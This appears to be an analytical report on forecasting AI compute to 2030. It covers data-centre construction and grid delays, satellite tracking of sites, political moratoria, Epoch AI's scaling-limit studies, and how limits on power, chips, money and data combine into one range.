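The longest waits are for power and electrical equipment. A utility used to need 12 to 18 months to connect a large data centre. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that a connection now takes four years or more, and that large transformers take two to four years. Generating power on site may not avoid the wait. In December 2025 The Information reported waits of five to seven years for large gas turbines, while makers of small ones had almost sold out until 2028.

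| Stage | Typical time | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| State air permit for on-site gas power | 5 months planned, at least 8 in one disputed case | grid application, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | 4 years or more | all other stages |
| Large gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | 5–7 years | all other stages |
| Large transformers | 2–4 years | all other stages |
| Construction | 12–18 months for a typical large site, 1–3.6 years to reach 1 GW | equipment deliveries |
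| Delivery and installation of chips | 3–6 months | the end of construction |

Because the stages overlap, the slowest one sets the opening date. Suppose a developer files for permits, applies to the grid and orders transformers on the day it buys the land. The permits take 8 months and construction another 18, so the buildings are ready after 26 months. The transformers arrive after 36 months and the grid connection after 48, so the site opens after four years. Finishing the buildings six months sooner would not change the opening date. The same steps would take more than nine years if done one after another.

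Overlapping the stages is risky, since a developer that orders transformers before it has a permit may end up with equipment it can't use. The grid connection is also hard to schedule. The grid operator simulates how the new site would change power flows at peak demand, works out which lines and substations need upgrading, and quotes a price. If another project further up the queue drops out, the operator may have to redo the study. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) gives a 2023 median wait of 55 months for new power plants, but data centers have a separate queue.

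### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

xAI finished Colossus, its first large data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. The investment firm BOND notes that builders need 234 days on average for a US house. Epoch AI puts the usual time for a data centre of that scale at about two years.

xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at first, and xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting for an upgrade. It needed both shortcuts, because an empty factory without power, or turbines without a building, would have left it waiting for the other.

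Few developers can copy this now that small turbines are so scarce. DataOne's attempt to build a site quickly in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius is probably more typical. It planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very fast, but suppliers delivered late, and the cooling and electrical equipment took longer to install than the shell took to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still quick for the industry.

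### Tracking sites by satellite and permit

Developers rarely announce that they are behind schedule, so analysts study satellite images of the sites. Free images, taken about every three days, are sharp enough to show cleared land and finished roofs. Epoch AI buys sharper images, counts the cooling units and their fans, and estimates power from the counts. It found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, by searching images for cleared land and recognising buildings like those at Amazon's campus in Indiana.

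Epoch AI estimates that a building will open 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI postpones the opening date until the equipment appears.

Permits show what the developer plans to add. Nearly every data centre has diesel generators for emergencies and needs an air-quality permit for them. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, and their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, though the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Permits can go out of date when a developer changes its plans.

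Using several sources is much safer than relying on one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first misidentified the type of cooling equipment and calculated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It misses many sites below 100 MW, and its coverage is thinner outside the US. Estimating the world total means multiplying the database's total by about 2.2, but the right multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3. The database is more useful for estimating when individual large sites will be completed. It includes planned sites only if construction has begun, so it extends only two or three years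 ahead.

Epoch AI's projections have been somewhat optimistic. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. By late November 2026, only three had done so: New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. The next largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, had 636 MW of IT power, or 760 to 890 MW for the whole site. At least two of the five were therefore behind schedule, even though all five were already under construction a year earlier.

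### Turning an announcement into a date and a size

A forecaster can estimate the completion date of each building on a campus separately. Suppose that in December 2026 a developer still promises 1 GW by the end of 2027, in four buildings of 250 MW each. Satellite images show new roofs on two buildings, a steel frame for the third and bare ground at the site of the fourth. Adding 150 days to the date the roofs appeared puts the first two buildings in service around May 2027.

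The forecaster then estimates the chance that each building will be running by a given date:

Expected capacity = sum over buildings of (planned capacity × chance of running by that date)

| Building | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First, roof finished | 90% | 98% |
| Second, roof finished | 90% | 98% |
| Third, frame only | 60% | 90% |
| Fourth, bare ground | 5% | 60% |
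| Expected capacity | about 610 MW | about 865 MW |

The chances here are invented for the example. In practice they should come from the record of similar projects. It also helps to forecast more than one date. In the example, the campus is expected to be 390 MW short at the end of 2027, but about two-thirds of that shortfall is gone a year later. SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction, likewise advises planners to use a range of opening dates for each project.

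The developer's experience should affect these chances. Core Scientific, a fairly new builder, was developing several sites for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. It first promised to begin handing them over by mid-2025, and later promised 250 MW by the end of that year. Permits, a redesign for newer Nvidia chips and bad weather delayed the work. In October 2025, satellite images showed several buildings at Denton with no cooling units. An experienced builder would have met some of the same problems but would probably have allowed time for them.

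If a project has no equipment on order and no grid connection agreement, its announced date is almost useless for predicting when it will open. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open in 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found no later news of it and no sign of work in satellite images. SynMax counted nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, that were at some point announced as opening in 2026. It now expects about 200 projects, totaling about 10 GW, to open that year.

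### How much is late

In February, Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm since renamed Currence, counted at least 16 GW of data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026, in about 140 projects, and judged that 30–50% of it was unlikely to open before the end of the year. Many news outlets reported in 2026 that half of the US capacity due that year would be late or cancelled, a figure that goes back to this worldwide estimate. In April Bloomberg used the firm's US data, which showed about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Within days other outlets were reporting that half of all data centres were being cancelled.

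Sightline was forecasting delays and had counted only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Even if half the capacity were late, 8 GW would still open in 2026, more than the record of just under 6 GW set in 2025.

The range is a judgment based on one year's experience. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) explains that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 slipped and that another 10% of projects had their dates quietly moved. Sightline's construction data would have supported a much gloomier forecast, with 69% of capacity late. Sightline saw no work on 11 of the 16 GW, and a site that takes 12 to 18 months to build can't open in December if nobody has started by February. For the range to be right, builders would have to become much faster, or Sightline must have missed a lot of construction.

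Knuhtsen and colleagues think it was missing a lot. Their satellite data showed more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers, not counting sites that other developers were building. In the six months to June 2026, they changed their end-of-year forecast by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites in North America and by less than 5% for rented ones. They had already left out most of the projects that others were now counting as delayed.

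SemiAnalysis has the stronger case on this point, because a satellite image of a building site is better evidence than the absence of a press release about one. But a forecast that doesn't change isn't necessarily right, and SemiAnalysis sells its data in competition with Sightline. The two firms' figures for 2027 are even further apart. In April, CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reported Sightline's count of 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW announced for 2027. In November, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reported that builders had started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the 20 largest states, or about 25 GW. Some of that work will have begun between April and November, but hardly enough to explain a fourfold difference.

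A third count covers projects in trouble at any stage. The Korean news site inews24, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in October that at least 47 large US projects had been delayed or withdrawn or had failed to win approval in 2026. This count treats a short delay the same as a refusal and gives no total in gigawatts, so it can't be subtracted from a forecast. According to CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Currence tracks more than 1,000 announced projects and expects that about half of announced US capacity will never be built.

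### Local opposition

Opposition from neighbours can lengthen a delay, as it did at Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico. Oracle's partners wanted to power the site with two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,000 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July 2026.

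Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. According to inews24, Oracle warned its partners in September that power might be late but kept its official schedule.

A Gallup survey described in The McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026) found that 71% of Americans oppose building a data centre in their area. By August 2026, more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). In July, New York became the first state to stop issuing permits for the largest sites, for up to a year.

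So far these measures have delayed little capacity, partly because many apply where few developers want to build. Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed, had less than 5 MW planned. Barkin and colleagues estimated in September that about 20 GW of projects were in places with local restrictions, but that only 1.5 GW faced delay. The other projects either had legal protection or didn't need the affected permit until after the pause.

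Texas is a bigger threat to the forecast because it has more planned capacity than any other state. Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections for data centres on 3 August, pending an audit, and the state froze environmental permits for them on 21 September. The permit freeze also blocks on-site gas power, the usual way round a slow grid connection. In November Texans elected Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. Barkin and colleagues calculated that waiting for those rules to take effect could make the freeze last almost a year.

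After the midterm elections, 158.6 GW of planned data center capacity is in nine states where the governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW faces new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

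| Estimate | What it counts | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | Capacity due in 2026 that may open late | World |
| About half | Announced capacity that will never be built | US |
| 47 projects | Large projects delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026 | US |
| 158.6 GW | Planned capacity in states whose governor backs a pause | US |
| 191 GW | Planned capacity facing new political risk | US |

The elections could remove far less than the 191 GW from a forecast. Planned capacity includes speculative projects and counts some projects more than once because they are filed in several places, so much of it would never have been built. At recent growth rates, all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2027 would need only about 104 GW, so most of the 191 GW would have stood empty until at least 2028. The new governors also promised pauses, which may only delay projects. Thomas adds that the 56.7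 GW already under construction across the country is less exposed.

It is better to estimate how delays would affect a particular year. Barkin and colleagues expect the US to add 62.2 GW in 2028, including about 18 GW, or close to 30%, in Texas. If the Texas projects were scheduled to open evenly over the year and all opened six months late, about 9 GW would move into 2029, a seventh of the US total for 2028. The real effect of a six-month delay should be smaller, because some projects already have their permits or have slack in their schedules. The loss for 2027 should be smaller still, because so much of that year's capacity is already under construction.

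### Do bigger projects take longer?

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in an Epoch AI article that building times would soon slow the growth of compute. Investors don't know what a much larger cluster would earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each increase requires larger construction projects than the last, so investors wait longer for the results.

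| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

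Lead time rises by four to five years as project size goes from $30 million to $300 billion, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase. Growth in compute slows because lead time rises with project size. If every project took three years, compute would arrive later but grow just as fast.

The article's main example is OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Edelman and Ho wrote that on this trend OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The first date is easy to check:

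Years to $1 trillion = ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) = 5.3

That period, counted from September 2025, ends at the beginning of 2031, or slightly earlier if OpenAI started with more than $15 billion. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the delay is 1.8 years if each increase takes a year. Elsewhere the article uses eight months per tenfold increase, which makes the delay shorter.

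| Assumption | Delay | Date of the trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No extra lead time | none | early 2031 |
| 8 months per tenfold increase | 1.2 years | spring 2032 |
| 1 year per tenfold increase | 1.8 years | late 2032 |
| 1 year for the first tenfold increase, 2 years for the next | 2.6 years | second half of 2033 |
| The article's own result | about 5 years | around 2035 |

The fourth row shows one interpretation of the article's remark that the delays accumulate, and it still gives a date before 2035. Adding the full four to five years for a new chip factory to the trend date would give 2035, but it would count some of the waiting twice, because OpenAI was already growing 2.2-fold a year with lead times of about two years. The simple calculation is easier to defend. An extra year per tenfold increase slows growth from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year, whereas reaching the trillion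 only in 2035 would mean growth of less than 1.6-fold a year.

The four largest companies' capital expenditure has since grown faster than the earlier trend, more than doubling in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Higher memory prices probably explain part of the rise, so compute will have grown less than these figures suggest. At least one construction date has also moved earlier. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projected in June 2026 that it would be finished in late 2027 or early 2028, though the two dates may refer to different phases.

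One reason is that investors could learn whether AI would pay before the next cluster was finished. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 came mostly from compute ordered earlier, and lenders could see it while new sites were still under construction. Edelman and Ho had written that better early evidence of returns would weaken their argument. They also noted that developers can shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have funding.

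The part of the argument about factories has held up better. The memory shortage has shown that AI companies can't shorten the wait for a new factory by much, no matter how much they spend. Forecasters can therefore use the known dates of sites and factories up to about 2028. Most of the sites and factories for later years haven't been started, so for those years a slowdown from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold growth is a reasonable assumption to test.

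## Combining the limits into one range

The estimates for power, chips and money are in different units, so they don't show directly which limit will stop growth first. The usual solution is to work out the largest training run that each limit would allow in a given year, express all the results in FLOP, and take the lowest. The conversion is:

Largest run = chips one developer can use × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × length of the run

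For a power limit, the forecaster first divides the available power by the power each chip needs.

A teaching calculator from Stanford applies the same idea to growth rates. By default, it assumes chip production grows by 45% a year, network speed by 35%, memory speed by 28% and energy by 15%, and it calculates that compute can grow by only 15%. Its makers describe it as a toy, and its result shows why the conversion to FLOP is needed. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, 15% more energy supports 61% more compute. A slow-growing input also doesn't limit compute while much of it is still unused.

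### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In August 2024, Epoch AI used this method to examine whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest run would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The study's estimate of the power needed starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed 1,700 watts including its share of servers, network and cooling, so the whole cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, however, chips would do 4 times as much work per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

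27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 = 5.6 GW, or about 6 GW

Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, so the calculation assumes a run of about seven months.

The study then estimated how much power one company could gather. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, which would grow to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Ordinary data centres would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI chips, probably Google, had about a third of them, and the study assumed that it could put 80% of its share into one training run:

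30 GW × 33% × 80% = 30 GW × 26% = about 8 GW

The run would have enough power, since 8 GW is more than the 6 GW it needs. But that margin could easily disappear, because the 30 GW left for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 GW would be left for AI, and if it grew by 20%, 59 GW would be left. The study's range for one company was 2 to 45 GW.

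The study projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In the middle of that range, one developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs only about 16 million if it lasts six months and the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

The data limit depends on a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, which recommends 20 tokens of training data for each of the model's parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

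Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP. The study also counted images and video to raise this limit, but nobody knows how many tokens of text a second of video is worth, so it used values from 2 to 290. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a fiftyfold range in the amount of data becomes a more than two-thousandfold range in FLOP.

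The last limit is latency, the minimum time each step of training takes. Training processes data in batches, finishing one before starting the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, and chips exchange results along the way. Adding chips can't remove these delays, and making the batches bigger stops helping beyond a certain size.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 (80% range) | Largest run (FLOP) |
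|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | no supply to estimate | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI drew values at random from these ranges many times. In each draw it took the larger of the two power figures, because a developer can choose between one site and several, and then the lowest of the four limits, because a training run must stay within all of them. It concluded that 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint and chips the next. This result is lower than the 8 GW alone would suggest, as is normal for this method, because in some draws power is plentiful but another limit is low. The typical minimum is therefore lower than the typical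 value of each individual limit.

The table doesn't include money as a limit. The study estimated that the hardware would cost roughly $200 billion and left open whether anyone would pay that much.

### How the answer has changed since

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extended current trends and examined reasons they might not hold. If those trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The most credible reasons it found for a departure from trend included a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of its own research.

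The earlier ceiling also depended heavily on how much of the world's installed AI computing capacity one training run could use. The 2024 study allowed 26%, but the 2025 work estimated that a leading run used about 2.5% while it was running. Training runs can therefore grow faster than total capacity for a while by taking a larger share. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and installed capacity 2.3 times, the share reaches the 26% limit after three and a half years, in early 2029. From then on, the largest run could grow only about as fast as total capacity.

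Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judged that neither energy nor chip production was likely to stop training runs from growing before 2030. They named continued investment as a major unknown. Their chip estimates draw on Epoch AI's 2024 study, so their agreement with that study isn't independent confirmation.

Views on which constraint is binding have changed several times. Epoch AI named power in 2024, while CNAS named chips in 2026, when memory was the scarcest part. For later years, the focus is now on money. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, it argues, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

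These views conflict less than they seem to, because some describe the current shortage and others describe the limit at a much larger scale. Shortages also shift, because high prices attract investment to whatever is scarce, and when its supply improves, something else runs short. Removing one shortage may add little output if the next limit is only slightly higher. In the estimate of Nvidia's 2026 production, memory supply limited output to 27 million H100-equivalents and packaging to 33 million, so unlimited memory would have raised output by only about a fifth.

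The table repeats the 2024 study's calculation with late-2026 figures but keeps its assumptions about shares. At 40% of peak speed, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.25×10²² FLOP in six months. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, each H100-equivalent will need about 0.4 kilowatts by the start of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A gigawatt costs about $10 billion a year.

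| Limit | Assumption to the start of 2030 | H100-equivalents for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, slow | Developer's spending grows 23% a year | 16 million | 2×10²⁹ |
| Money, fast | Developer's spending grows 80% a year | 54 million | 7×10²⁹ |
| Power | US has 100 GW for AI | 65 million | 8×10²⁹ |
| Chips, slow | World stock grows 1.8-fold a year | 55 million | 7×10²⁹ |
| Chips, fast | World stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 240 million | 3×10³⁰ |

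The 23% is the growth rate of the large cloud companies' cash flow. Both money rows are conservative estimates, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. The last row is out of reach because a world stock that large would need about 360 GW of power, more than RAND's highest forecast for 2030.

A ceiling of 2×10²⁹ to 8×10²⁹ FLOP therefore looks reasonable for 2030. The bottom of that range matches the 2024 result, but the limiting factor is now money rather than power. Going from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to 2×10²⁹ in mid-2030 would take growth of 3.3 times a year, well below the recent trend of about five times a year.

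Actual runs could be smaller than the ceiling because developers may not want to give so much compute to one model. Using 80% of a company's chips for six months takes 40% of its compute for the year, while OpenAI probably used less than an eighth of its 2025 compute for final training runs. If a developer put 20% of its chips into its largest run, that run would be a quarter of the size shown in the table.

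### When limits move together

Suppose power, chips and money each have a 50% chance of allowing compute to grow at a certain rate. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them allow it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If either all three allow it or none does, the chance is 50%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of four, although the estimate for each limit is the same in both.

Limits usually move together because they share a cause. Suppose investors are equally likely to be confident or nervous about AI over the next few years. Each limit has an 80% chance of allowing the growth if they are confident and a 20% chance if they are nervous, so its overall chance is still 50%. The chance that all three limits allow it is 51% in the confident case and 1% in the nervous one, which averages to 26%.

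Investor confidence tends to move chip supply, power and construction in the same direction. Higher expected returns lead to larger chip orders, more deposits for grid connections and more loans for buildings, and a fall in confidence reduces all of them. Epoch AI's 2024 study accounted for this with a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production. If each pair of limits in the example had that correlation, the answer would again be about 25%.

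The study's correlations were chosen by judgement, and two of them seem to have the wrong sign. The study gives the length of training runs a correlation of +0.5 with both power growth and chip production growth. Its stated reason is that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, but that would make both correlations negative. With the positive sign, the draws tend to combine plentiful power with long runs and scarce power with short ones, which makes the range too wide.

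Policy can also link limits that look separate. The 2026 freeze in Texas covered both grid connections and permits for on-site gas plants, so a developer who had counted on gas as a fallback lost both options. When either source would be enough, such a link makes a delay more likely. If the grid and on-site gas each have a 50% chance of being available on time, the chance of having at least one is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they are always on time or late together.

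Some links work in the opposite direction. A company with a fixed budget that pays more for memory has less left for buildings. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips, but the powered sites meant for those chips would stand empty, and electricity would stop being scarce. A forecaster who applied a single positive correlation to all the limits would miss these effects.

### When one input can replace another

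Taking the lowest ceiling ignores the fact that a developer who runs out of one input can often make up for it, at least partly, with another. For a developer short of electricity, a chip that does 40% more work per watt is as good as 40% more power.

Distributed training lets several medium-sized sites replace one very large site. Distance is a small obstacle. In the 2024 study's example, an 11,000 km loop of fibre-optic cable joins the main US data-centre regions. The speed of light in glass means each synchronisation would take at least 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million synchronisations in 300 days. If the sites process 60 million tokens between synchronisations, that is enough for a run of 6×10³¹ FLOP. The amount of data to send is a larger obstacle. With a single modern network switch at each site, every exchange would take about 5 seconds and the limit would be only 3×10²⁸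 FLOP. Adding switches and fibre raises the limit to between 3×10²⁹ and 2×10³¹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

Developers can also train for longer when they are short of chips or power, but they have used up much of this option. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects it to reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers will need to replace that third to keep compute growing at the same rate.

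Compute can even replace data, because a model can generate many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, check which are right, and learn from those. The 2024 study estimated that this method would roughly double the compute needed for a run, but left it out of the main estimate because it was unproven at scale. A year later, *AI in 2030* expected developers to use such data to train models to reason. A data shortage now looks more like a need for extra compute than a separate limit, at least where a computer can check the answers.

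### Letting the model choose the investment

In all of these calculations, the forecaster decides beforehand how much money will be available. But investment depends on what AI earns, which depends on earlier investment. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) includes this loop. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which produce more capable AI. The AI takes over some of people's tasks, the economy produces more, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

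An imaginary "social planner" decides how much of the world's output to invest each year. The planner tries to maximize the total value of people's consumption, now and in the future, counting future consumption somewhat less.

With the model's default settings, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies had $380 billion in capital expenditure that year.

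The planner spends so much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and that AI able to do all their tasks would capture much of that value. Reaching that point even a year earlier could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. In a similar calculation in the 2024 study, if full automation made people's wealth almost unlimited, it would be worth giving up 26% of consumption every year to have it in 20 years instead of 30. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that enough compute leads to full automation.

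They also depend on the planner being able to spend the money. At $45 billion per gigawatt, $25 trillion would pay for about 560 GW of data centres. All US power stations together generate less than 500 GW on average, and the AI chips sold worldwide in 2026 need only about 26 GW, so the planner could not have bought enough chips to fill those data centres.

*GATE* allows the order because it treats haste as expensive but never impossible. The more compute the planner adds in a year, the more each unit costs:

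Price paid ÷ normal price = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here g is the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, and a and χ set how quickly the price rises. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding as much compute as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding ten times as much costs 44 times the normal price. In the model, a planner who expects a large enough prize will pay that, but a real buyer who offers 44 times the normal price for chips still has to wait if the factory hasn't been built. Edelman and Ho's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published by Epoch AI, calls the $25 trillion dubious and notes that the model doesn't represent such waiting times very explicitly.

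Delays rule out the $25 trillion, but they don't explain why companies spent so much less, or why memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024 instead of building factories. Potlogea and Ho tested a version of the model in which AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. In that version, AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still roughly $16 trillion. They acknowledge they can't identify the main reason for the remaining gap.

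The planner is probably part of the reason, because no company can collect the whole benefit of automation or borrow against it. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, adds that companies also ignore harms to others, such as the possibility of losing control of weapons. A planner who counted those harms might want less investment than the model recommends. Golub also calls some of the model's assumptions about the cost of rapid expansion controversial.

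Epoch AI presents the model's results as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts, and warns that the numbers are unreliable. The feedback loop is still useful for a forecast beyond 2028. If revenue from AI grows much larger, the limit on money will rise, and a forecaster who holds it fixed will predict too little compute. To get usable numbers, the forecaster could keep the loop but cap each year's additions at what existing factories and those under construction can supply.

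Wachter and Wachter instead work backward from investment. They take companies' actual and planned investment up to 2027 and calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify it. Their method can't show whether the companies are right, but it avoids predicting investment that nobody is making or planning.

### Probability ranges and named scenarios

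A forecaster can present the combined result as a range with probabilities or a few named scenarios. Bengio and colleagues do both. They report a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also describe four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the stalling scenario, investment may drop sharply or developers may fail to get enough compute. In the continuing scenario, there is no substantial limit on compute or data before 2030.

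At the 2023 level of US generation, the survey figure of 7.4% is about 310 TWh a year, or 50 GW of capacity at 70% utilisation. That is half of Ostrovsky's extrapolation of 100 GW, so the experts apparently expected a slowdown or started from older data. In 2031 anyone will be able to check which forecast was closer. The OECD's four scenarios can't be scored this way, because the OECD calls them all plausible without saying how likely each one is.

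Probabilities are most useful to someone who has to choose a quantity. For example, a utility deciding how large a substation to build needs to know the chance that demand will exceed each possible capacity. Probabilities also suit uncertainties made up of many small parts, such as the opening dates of a hundred buildings.

A single range works less well when the future depends on one large event. Suppose there is a 60% chance that funding continues and the compute added each year grows by a factor of 2.5 annually, and a 40% chance that funding dries up and the factor falls to 1.7. After four years, annual additions would be 39 times as large in the first case and 8 times as large in the second. The weighted average is 27, but a company that planned for 27 would be badly prepared for either case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that small differences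 in an exponential growth rate multiply so quickly that the mean or median forecast may not help much with decisions.

Scenarios handle such cases better because each one describes a consistent set of circumstances. In a funding collapse, for example, chip orders fall, power becomes easier to get and half-finished sites go up for sale, all at the same time. A government or company can check whether its plan would survive a collapse without knowing how likely one is. However, readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely, or believe the most vivid one.

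For compute, it makes sense to combine scenarios with ranges. The forecaster defines a few scenarios around events that move several limits together, such as a funding collapse, a long halt in Taiwanese chip production or a national freeze on data-centre permits. Each scenario gets a probability and its own range. The forecaster can then change the probability of a funding collapse after an event like the October 2026 sell-off without re-estimating every power line and chip factory.

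## Turning a forecast of compute into a forecast of AI progress

To turn a range for world compute into a forecast of what AI will be able to do, the forecaster needs two more estimates. The first is how much of that compute will belong to the few developers who make the most capable models. The second, which is much less certain, is how much better their models will get as their compute grows.

### The leading developers' share of world compute

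Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. A developer can't outgrow the world for long, because its share rises every year:

Share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^t

If the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8 years, late in 2030. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the world's.

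That date could easily be earlier. World compute grew only 2.6-fold in the most recent year, and at that rate the two companies would reach 80% in early 2029. Other developers want the chips too. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total together. If they had 40% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they would reach 80% in about 2.4 years.

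Fourfold growth in compute still looked realistic for 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. That triples the budget, and each dollar buys about 30% more compute, so compute would grow roughly fourfold. OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply slightly slower growth. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts by the end of that year. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold before.

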